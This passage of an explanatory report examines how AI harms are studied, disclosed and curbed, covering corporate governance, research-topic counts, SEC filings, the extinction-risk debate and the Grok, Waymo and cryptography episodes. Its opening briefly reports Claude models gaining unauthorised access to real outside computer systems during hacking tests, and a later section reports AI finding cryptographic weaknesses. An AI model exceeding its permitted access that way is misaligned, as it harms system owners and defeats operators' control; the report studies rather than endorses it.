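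Anthropic's response to a series of security incidents has been mixed. In four tests of hacking skills, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back. NASA's engineers also began by looking for a cause specific to one flight. However, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Nobody at NASA made the equivalent check, a chart of every flight, before Challenger.

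More worryingly, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and new biological weapons between its February and August reports. A revised threshold is not necessarily looser, but when a company changes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has learned something or got used to the risk.

On the whole, competition explains these companies' conduct better than normalisation does. People who have normalised a danger no longer notice it, but Anthropic raised its own risk rating, and staff at both companies argue openly about whether to stop. The companies appear to see the risk and carry on largely because they expect others to. If so, penalties or inspections that apply to every developer will change their conduct more than better analysis will.

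### What corporate structures enforce

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form allows directors to pursue the mission and the interests of people the company affects, along with shareholders' profits. It protects directors who give up revenue for safety but does not require them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so someone harmed by a model cannot enforce the mission. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

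Shareholders can also abandon the form. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation the year before.

Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors, which gives some power to people who do not profit from moving quickly. But Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, and Mowshowitz found in the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. The trust is therefore a weak check on decisions that the founders and staff agree on. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) concludes that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room" at a time when a stock market listing adds pressure for profit.

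At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls a public benefit corporation under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Public officials can enforce those terms, which makes them firmer than a mission statement, but they are not permanent. A critic told Fortune that if the structure lowered OpenAI's share price, he would not be surprised if the company asked to change the terms. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, and has no comparable structure.

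California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so the state can now enforce some safety promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents for the law. Calvin describes Anthropic's as weaker than its main policy, with nothing binding on models it uses only internally. OpenAI's covers internal use only "in some cases". Amodei defends Anthropic's separate document as necessary for flexibility. Companies that can be fined for breaking a promise have good reason to promise less, and they may promise very little unless the law also sets a minimum.

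## Which harms get studied, disclosed and debated

The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies concentrate on a few catastrophes rather than on harms such as scam advertisements, loneliness among users and turbine noise. A harm that few people study is easier to leave unaddressed, because nobody outside the company can say how large it is or what would reduce it. Several research teams have therefore counted how often different harms appear in scientific papers, companies' reports to investors and the news.

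### What AI researchers write about

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "persuasion". After dividing credit for joint papers, they found such words in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

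Those percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers each group wrote (67 of 1,527 for companies and 217 of 3,578 for universities), not of their safety papers. The low figure for universities suggests that commercial interest is only part of the explanation. The categories are more informative than the totals, so this table converts the team's counts for each category into papers per 1,000.

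| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the rate universities did, but about medicine and misinformation at well under half the universities' rate. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a court case, so work on accuracy helps sell the product. Misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer. This pattern would be expected if commercial interest steered research, though universities also have medical schools, which gives them a non-commercial reason to write more about medicine. Both groups wrote little about persuasion, flattery and addiction, at about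 the same rate.

A keyword search misses papers that use other words. In March 2025, the last month of the sample, OpenAI and MIT published their trial of heavy ChatGPT use and a companion study of emotional conversations. Neither title contains any of the team's search terms for this category ("sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward hacking"), though the papers may also have come out too late to be included. The team also left out system cards, in which companies report how they tested a new model. Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety, compared with 12% for universities. The 4% is therefore reasonable evidence of which subjects companies choose, but poor evidence of how hard they work on safety.

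*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reports a similar search of about 18,000 papers from the leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences of 2025. More than 2,000 were about AI safety, and ten were about harm to users' thinking or mental health. The search found no papers on *deskilling*, the loss of a skill from letting a machine do the work, and only two on addiction in four years of proceedings.

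Chalkidis and Søgaard did not check these results by hand because there were too many papers. Their search terms also left out "sycophancy", so a paper on flattery counted only if it used another of their terms. But even if the search found only one relevant paper in ten, the true number would be 100, still less than 5% of the safety papers.

Some of the missing work appeared elsewhere. In 2025, a team made up mostly of Microsoft researchers surveyed more than 300 office workers and found that those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. They presented the survey at a human–computer interaction conference that Chalkidis and Søgaard did not count. The same year, a Lancet journal published a study of experienced doctors in Poland. After the doctors grew used to AI assistance, the share of their unassisted colonoscopies in which they found precancerous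 growths fell from 28% to 22%.

So researchers do know something about deskilling, but there is little work on it by people who build and train models, since they publish their methods at the conferences in the count. A doctor can show that skills fade but cannot retrain the assistant. This especially affects the question, one of the four, of whether a workable remedy exists, because a well-known harm can still lack one if nobody has tried to design it.

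A good part of the reason is that some harms are harder to measure than others. Software can check a thousand chatbot replies for racial slurs in minutes. Dependence develops over weeks and many conversations, so researchers have to follow real people, with their consent and usually with ethics board approval. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with researchers, reports that companies and nonprofits often lack any formal ethics review for such work. This is a real obstacle, but a rich company can overcome it, as OpenAI did in its trial with MIT.

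Chalkidis and Søgaard also blame corporate incentives, the pull of regulation towards harms that laws already cover, academics' need for quick publications, and industry's capture of academic research. They admit that this list rests heavily on their own perception. Their data give a reason to doubt that capture is a cause, because they found broadly the same priorities when they repeated the search on the main conference on fairness and accountability, where many of the industry's critics publish.

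### Studies that companies published or held back

Companies have since published more about how people use their products. A study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and outside economists reported 700 million users by mid-2025 and found that about 70% of use was unrelated to work. Chalkidis and Søgaard criticize the study for treating the replacement of human help with cheap AI help as a welfare gain, without asking whether it might do harm. In a 2026 study done at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave some of 52 programmers an AI assistant while they learned something new. Those with the assistant understood the code less well afterwards and were not significantly faster. The sample was small, but a company determined to hide deskilling would be very unlikely to publish this result.

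There is also evidence that companies have held back studies, most clearly Meta's unpublished experiment on leaving Facebook. Google DeepMind's output of papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that it may have deliberately published less for competitive reasons. Keeping a training method from rivals is different from hiding a harm, but a review that delays papers on methods can easily delay papers on harms too. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic damage AI might do, according to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research.

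Sometimes a company holds evidence of a harm but barely looks at it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search millions of ChatGPT messages for disturbing material and could not keep up. A company in that position can truthfully say it does not know how common a harm is.

Outsiders don't know which studies companies begin, so they cannot count the ones that are never released. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) suggests requiring companies to get an ethics board's approval for research on people, and perhaps to register each study in advance, as drug companies do with clinical trials. Comparing the register with journals would then show what share of the studies was never published. Companies could avoid such a rule by calling a study ordinary product development, as they already do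 with most of their experiments on users, so the rule would need a firm definition of research.

### How money, data and jobs steer research

Sociologists, including David Hess and Scott Frickel, use the term *undone science* for research that the public or campaigners would find useful but that nobody with the means has carried out. Undone science is hard to prove because it leaves no report that a court could order released, and because most studies that nobody has done are missing for mundane reasons. A convincing case needs someone who wanted to do the study but could not get the data or the money. Meta's refusal to let staff study teenagers' health meets that standard, but the search that found no papers on deskilling does not, because perhaps nobody tried to write one.

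Companies have far more money for AI research than universities do. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By 2024 industry was producing 90% of notable AI models. Company papers also attract more citations. Those that Strauss and colleagues collected averaged 78 each, compared with 22 for the university papers. When companies drop a subject, it therefore loses some of its most influential authors.

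Companies get more control from their data than from their money. Only the developer has the full record of what users asked, how the model replied, which failures staff logged and what internal tests found. Outsiders work from press reports, public tests and the occasional batch of released chats. Companies that do give academics access typically restrict it and keep a right to approve publication, according to Strauss and colleagues, who call this secrecy economically rational because logs that reveal bias or manipulation can become evidence in a lawsuit.

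A company can steer a field by choosing which researchers get its data, without asking anyone to change a conclusion. Suppose 50 researchers study teenagers' phone habits and 50 study the design of feeds. A platform gives data to 30 of the first group and 5 of the second, and each researcher with data publishes three papers for every one published by a researcher without it. By the time those without data have published one paper each, the first group has produced 110 papers and the second 60. Almost two-thirds of the papers are about habits, although the researchers were evenly split and every paper may be honest.

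Something like this may have happened to research on social media. According to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), half of such studies in top journals have industry ties that ought to be disclosed, such as past funding, collaboration or employment. Most of these ties are not disclosed, and reviewers and editors often have them too. The ties are mainly among a small group of scientists with long relationships with companies. Research with industry ties tends to focus on topics other than the effects of platform-wide features, and it gets more attention from policymakers and the press.

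That is a correlation. Companies may have funded people who were already studying something else, and a grant from ten years ago need not influence anyone. But companies also fund people this way in the example of the 100 researchers, where no individual is biased. Disclosure would help readers judge a single paper but would do little to change the balance between subjects.

Job prospects also influence what researchers study, though their effect is harder to measure. Strauss and colleagues note that experts constantly move between universities and company laboratories. A young academic who hopes to join a company laboratory has some reason to choose subjects the laboratories value. Prejudice among researchers also affects what gets studied. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* thought that people in AI safety tend to look down on work from traditional academia, where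 most research on human subjects is done.

Strauss and colleagues propose requiring companies to open their records in tiers. Approved academics would see limited samples with personal details protected, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand anything. In return, companies would get some legal protection for what they disclosed. Banks already have a similar arrangement, since they must report suspicious transactions and cannot be sued for reports made in good faith. But conversations with chatbots are often more intimate than bank transfers, and removing a name does not make a long, personal conversation anonymous. The proposal is therefore easier to accept for error logs and test results than for chats.

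### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to report important events to their shareholders, so their filings could record harms that they do not publish as research. To check whether they do, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 listed companies. They then searched the annual, quarterly and special reports that each company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the 12 months after each incident.

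The filings described four of the 307 incidents in enough detail for a reader to identify them. For three others, the company reported a resulting lawsuit or investigation but did not clearly describe what had happened. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and that language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases. For the remaining 22, the filings contained nothing relevant.

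The count depends on judgement in borderline cases. A second person who coded a sample of the incidents disagreed with the first about all three lawsuit cases, so Chincholikar and Chawla treat seven as an upper bound. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents that had seemed to be missing, and found none that the search had overlooked. That result is still compatible with a miss rate of about 7%, or roughly 20 more incidents, which would leave more than 90% absent.

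This should not be read as concealment. Securities law requires companies to disclose what is *material*, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an uncertain event, materiality depends on the event's probability and size. If Meta faced a 10% chance of a $500 million penalty, the expected cost would be $50 million, or 0.025% of its 2025 revenue. Harm to victims enters this calculation only if they can make the company pay for it, so a rule written for shareholders will usually leave out externalities.

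The incidents that did appear in the filings fit this explanation. Zillow reported losing about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors recorded a $478 million charge for restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car company. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared, nor did any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI. The press had already reported all 307 incidents, so investors could have learned of them from the news.

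Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents in the sample. The sample excludes another 243 incidents because they involved private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the passages were generic. A warning that AI "may produce errors" takes little effort to write and protects a company against shareholders who later claim they were misled.

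*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents count as material, citing the agency's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires companies to report a material breach within four days. This would make reports faster and more comparable, but they would still serve investors first. A duty to notify the people harmed, or a regulator acting for them, needs a different kind of law, such as the EU's postponed rule on serious incidents.

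### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

News coverage also influences which harms get attention, and some critics think that coverage of extinction risk crowds out other harms. In 2023, leaders of AI laboratories signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterwards, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In the critics' view, companies could discuss extinction risk at length without changing their products.

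*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the critics' argument into steps. Critics claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and gives technology executives a larger part in policy, and that this draws effort away from real harms. Each step is open to question. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the talk as well. More investment does not necessarily reduce attention to present harms, and may increase it. The article accepts that executives who fend off regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms. But that is an objection to the lobbying, which would be just as harmful if the executives talked about curing cancer.

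Others reply that the two concerns support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make later catastrophes more likely. For example, if engagement-optimised feeds left half a country unwilling to believe its health authorities, a dangerous pandemic would be harder to stop, whether or not AI helped start it. Some remedies, such as independent audits and whistleblower protection, also address both concerns.

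*Big bang, low bar* argues that extinction risk deserves attention on its own merits, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The principle is sound, and *Nature*'s headline does not seem to account for it. But the principle cannot determine how to divide a budget. Each hour a safety team spends on biological weapons leaves one less for lonely users, even if both are worth the time.

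The most direct evidence comes from three experiments that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran in 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news items about either extinction from AI, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. Everyone then rated the dangers of AI.

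Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the 0.12-point increase could easily be due to chance. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a slight, statistically insignificant rise. On balance, the distraction effect on individual readers is probably small or absent.

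The experimental results may not apply to newspapers and parliaments. People can rate one harm as more worrying without rating another as less so, but a newspaper has limited space. The control group read nothing, whereas in a real newspaper an article on extinction may replace one on scams. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

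News coverage offers a partial check. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an AI model to sort 16,312 English-language articles that mentioned AI harms. The articles appeared in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and each could fall under several headings.

| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
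| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including mental health and over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Extinction took up a modest share of the coverage even when the argument about it was loudest. The model put about 15% of a hand-checked sample in a clearly wrong category, and paywalls and dead links kept the team from reading about three-quarters of the articles it found. Those problems matter for the gap between 7.2% and 8.3% but can hardly explain the one between 7.2% and 50.6%. Counting articles also gives a front-page story and a short notice equal weight. The environment was the neglected subject, with about 300 articles, though the sample ends before most of the dispute over xAI's turbines.

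Campaigners who worry about extinction have their own reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more than those about extinction. Some of the team work for groups that want to mobilise the public, which gave them a practical interest in the result but also a reason to want it to be accurate.

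The argument that a focus on extinction distracts from other harms is somewhat stronger for research inside companies. Strauss and colleagues argue that a philosophy centred on extinction, along with commercial incentives, moved corporate research towards model behaviour and away from what happens when people use the models. They trace these ideas through the people and institutions behind them. This makes the influence plausible but doesn't separate it from the commercial motive, since a company that wanted to avoid studying its own customers would have shifted its research in much the same way.

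Legislation is only superficially similar. Three large states passed laws on catastrophic risk while Colorado postponed its law on discrimination, but Colorado's law applied to employers and lenders across the state, so it had many more potential opponents than laws that bind a handful of developers. Most of those potential opponents had no reason to care about extinction either way.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom attack each other's field in their papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used an AI model to score 3,536 papers from the two fields on how they treated the other. The model classified 95.4% as not engaging with the other field, 32 papers as attacking it and 59 as trying to connect the two. (Kasirzadeh also works at Google DeepMind.) Many of the papers that did not engage solve a narrow technical problem and have no reason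 to discuss the other field's priorities. Still, the result suggests that hostility does less harm than the two groups working on related problems, such as how to check what a model is doing, without reading each other's work.

### Shifting responsibility to users

Public debate can also focus on a company's customers and overlook the company itself. The opinion article *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) gives examples. ChatGPT carries the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Replika warns that its chatbot is not equipped to give advice. After Sam Altman remarked that politeness to ChatGPT wastes computing power, people debated whether to stop saying thank you.

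Energy figures per question can mislead because they leave out companies and their regulators. Altman has put an average ChatGPT question at 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, someone who asks 20 fewer questions a day would save about 2.5 kilowatt-hours a year. xAI's turbines in Southaven, at the capacity they had reached by July 2026, could generate that in five-thousandths of a second. Millions of people cutting back together would make a difference, since the power is for their questions. But only the company and its regulator can decide whether a turbine has pollution controls.

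Warnings about errors are harder to judge. Maitra and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, and they object that a small notice leaves the checking to the user while the assistant keeps writing confidently. They accept that some users, such as lawyers who cite cases in court, have a duty to check. The difference is whether the user can catch the mistake. A lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes, but someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom usually does so because she doesn't know the answer, and telling her to check important information leaves her to find it herself.

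Blaming the user is also convenient in court. OpenAI, for example, responded to the Raine family's lawsuit by saying that their son had broken its terms of use. A user's conduct may be relevant to what caused a harm, but it doesn't settle whether the company could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. A company that knows people will ignore a rule also knows that its product will be used in ways the rule forbids.

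Maitra and colleagues go further, drawing on climate change research to claim that moral arguments about individuals crowd out political ones because public attention is limited. Critics of extinction talk propose the same mechanism, and Hoes and Gilardi's results are a reason not to take it for granted. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on whether reading about users' responsibility for AI harms affects people's support for regulation.

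Companies can often do more than warn. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that AI assistants already stop answering free accounts for several hours once a user reaches a limit, which companies set to control costs. The same mechanism could protect a teenager who has been talking to a chatbot since midnight, so a company could not reasonably say that it lacks the means to intervene. It might still reasonably refuse to impose a compulsory limit on adults, which would be much more intrusive and could cut off someone in distress at a bad moment.

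## Harms that were acted on quickly

Companies and governments sometimes curb a profitable AI system within days, so commercial or strategic interests alone do not determine whether a harm goes unaddressed. In 2026, companies or officials acted quickly on sexualised images made by Grok, driverless cars on Californian freeways, and weaknesses that AI found in the cryptography protecting the internet.

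### Grok's sexualised images

Newswav reports that on 29 December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, gave users a tool for altering photos of real people with Grok. Users typed a request and Grok posted the result on X. Many asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. The people in the photos had no part in the exchange. Users needed only ordinary pictures that those people had posted online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

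The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. CCDH used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X up to 8 January, then scaled up the results. It counted 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. About 0.5% of the sample appeared to be sexualised images of children, which scales up to roughly 23,000 images.

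The estimate for children therefore rests on about 100 images, and by chance alone the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The 3 million estimate has very little sampling error, but it depends on what counts as sexualised. CCDH included images of people in swimwear or underwear (The Daily Aus, *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*) and did not assess whether they had consented (Particle.news, *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*). Some of the images were therefore harmless, such as one of Musk himself in a bikini, which he reposted. But if even a tenth of the 3 million were made without consent, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

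X first put the responsibility on its users, warning at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the "same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January it limited the tool to paying users, who are easier to trace because they have given their payment details. But the harm to the person in the photo is the same whether or not the user pays, and X could now sell subscriptions to people who wanted such images.

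Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on using Grok to undress people in images. It banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes and blocked the feature in countries where it was illegal. Some governments then lifted their bans, according to the OECD's AI-written summary *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). Unlike a fine several years later, a block that ends once the company fixes the problem gives it a reason to do so soon.

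X introduced these restrictions only 16 days after launching the tool, so technical difficulty is a poor explanation for launching without them. The restrictions did not end the harm. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, and some that X had removed were still available at their direct web addresses, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform.

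The official investigations have taken much longer than the bans. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation nine months after it began (*Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), published in December, describes the European Commission's investigation as still a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

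An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect that same week, about 11 months after the scandal. The same legislative package gave makers of hiring software another 16 months to comply. Legislators can therefore set an early date when they want to, though a tool that undresses people is easier to define than a fair hiring system.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a driver's video of it spread widely. On 11 November, California's Department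 of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the incidents at the construction site caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

The DMV could act within six days because companies need its permission to run driverless cars. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the agency restricted both of Waymo's permits, one for public service and one for driverless testing. It did not first have to persuade a court that Waymo had hurt anyone. The restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *Hazard to Public Safety*, so any delay hurts the company. xAI's turbines, by contrast, kept running during the legal dispute over them.

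California has also long required companies testing driverless cars to report collisions, and a federal order has required crash reports since 2021. These rules make it hard for a carmaker to leave its crashes uncounted, whereas no platform publishes how common scam advertisements are. But crash reports would have missed the incident on Highway 101, because nobody crashed. Unlike NASA with its O-rings, the DMV treated repeated near misses as a warning, acting on a pattern of "recurring incursions" into construction zones that had continued despite earlier corrections.

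The ban may not have made people safer. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026. If passengers switch to human drivers, some may suffer injuries they would have avoided in a Waymo.

As a rough calculation, suppose that human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles and Waymo has 82% fewer, or 0.18. Moving a million miles of trips to human drivers then adds 0.82 injury crashes. Suppose also that one in every 100 incursions into a construction zone would kill a worker, and that a death counts as much as 20 ordinary injury crashes. The expected harm from each incursion is then equal to 0.2 injury crashes. Under these assumptions, the ban does more good than harm if Waymo's cars would otherwise enter construction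 zones more than about four times per million miles.

These numbers are invented, apart from the 82%, and that figure is an average across all the roads Waymo uses, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a car drives at freeway speed towards people repairing the road. The DMV also kept the restriction narrow. Waymo could still drive on city streets, and it was giving more than half a million rides a week nationwide. A short ban on the roads where the fault had appeared seems proportionate, but the case for it weakens the longer it lasts, unless the DMV has evidence that the cars are still entering construction zones.

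According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every other market, although the order covered only California. Waymo had good reason to be careful, because California had suspended the permits of its rival Cruise in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding its robotaxis.

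### Weaknesses in cryptography

Banks, browsers and messaging apps protect data with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. In RSA, a widely used method, the public key contains the product of two very large secret primes. A computer can multiply the primes instantly, but recovering them from the product should take impractically long. A mathematical shortcut could let an attacker read private messages or impersonate a website.

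On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and said they were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping develop new attacks. They did not name the affected methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

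The government had issued its first public warning three days earlier. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The same day the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies backed the call to upgrade. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

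Officials had been working on the problem privately for much longer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials had been talking to the companies since the summer and had asked them to pause this research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused it, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

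*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause and says it is not slowing AI. But OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that how companies do such sensitive work was a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make", which fits the reports better than the denial. Without the dates of the discoveries, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies and the government took days or months to respond.

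Temporarily keeping the details of a known weakness secret is easy to defend, because replacing cryptography takes time and an attacker who learned the method could use it before hospitals and banks had upgraded. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, do not expect to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems until the first half of 2027.

A pause in the search for further weaknesses is harder to justify. The flaws have always been in the mathematics, so researchers in other countries can find them too. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The NSA itself warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later (notice quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*), and that store grows every month that defenders don't know about a weakness.

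The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work. A pause of a few weeks to secure the findings would be proportionate to that risk, but an open-ended pause would leave American defenders waiting for others to make the same discoveries.

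According to the Reuters report, the NSA is also considering permanent rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and give the agency the first look at any significant finding. This would give the NSA a conflict of interest, because a weakness that exposes Americans' messages also exposes those of foreign governments. The agency could gain intelligence by delaying a warning about the weakness, and the harm would then go unaddressed despite the government's quick initial action.

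The public warning is some evidence that this has not happened so far, since it also prompts foreign governments to upgrade. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA even told operators of classified systems to remove several methods it does not approve, some of them widely used on websites. But its guidance did not specify which methods the discoveries affect. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that cryptographers should receive briefings and be free to talk, because people panic without solid information. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply that week, although experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said they had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption.

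### What made fast action possible

| | Grok's images | Waymo on freeways | Weak cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the public see the problem? | Yes, on X | Yes, partly through a video | No |
| Was there an identifiable victim? | Yes, often a named person | No reported injuries | None known |
| Who could stop it? | X, and governments able to block Grok | The DMV, through permits | The companies, under government pressure |
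| Did it threaten the state itself? | No | No | Yes |
| Time to first known restriction | 11 days after launch | 6 days after the Highway 101 incident | Unknown |

In the case of Grok, it probably helped that anyone could see what had happened and to whom. But neither condition is necessary. The cryptographic weaknesses had no known victims and were invisible to the public, yet the danger to the government's own secrets was enough to prompt action. A strategic interest can therefore speed up action on a harm when the state is among those at risk, although the same kind of interest helped exempt military AI from the EU's AI Act.

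In all three cases, someone could stop the activity without first winning a lawsuit. Scam advertising also has many identifiable victims, but Americans who sue Meta must overcome Section 230. Taiwan's regulators, by contrast, could threaten fines, and they got results before the deadline. The NSA's formal powers over cryptography research are unclear, but the companies knew that the government had used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

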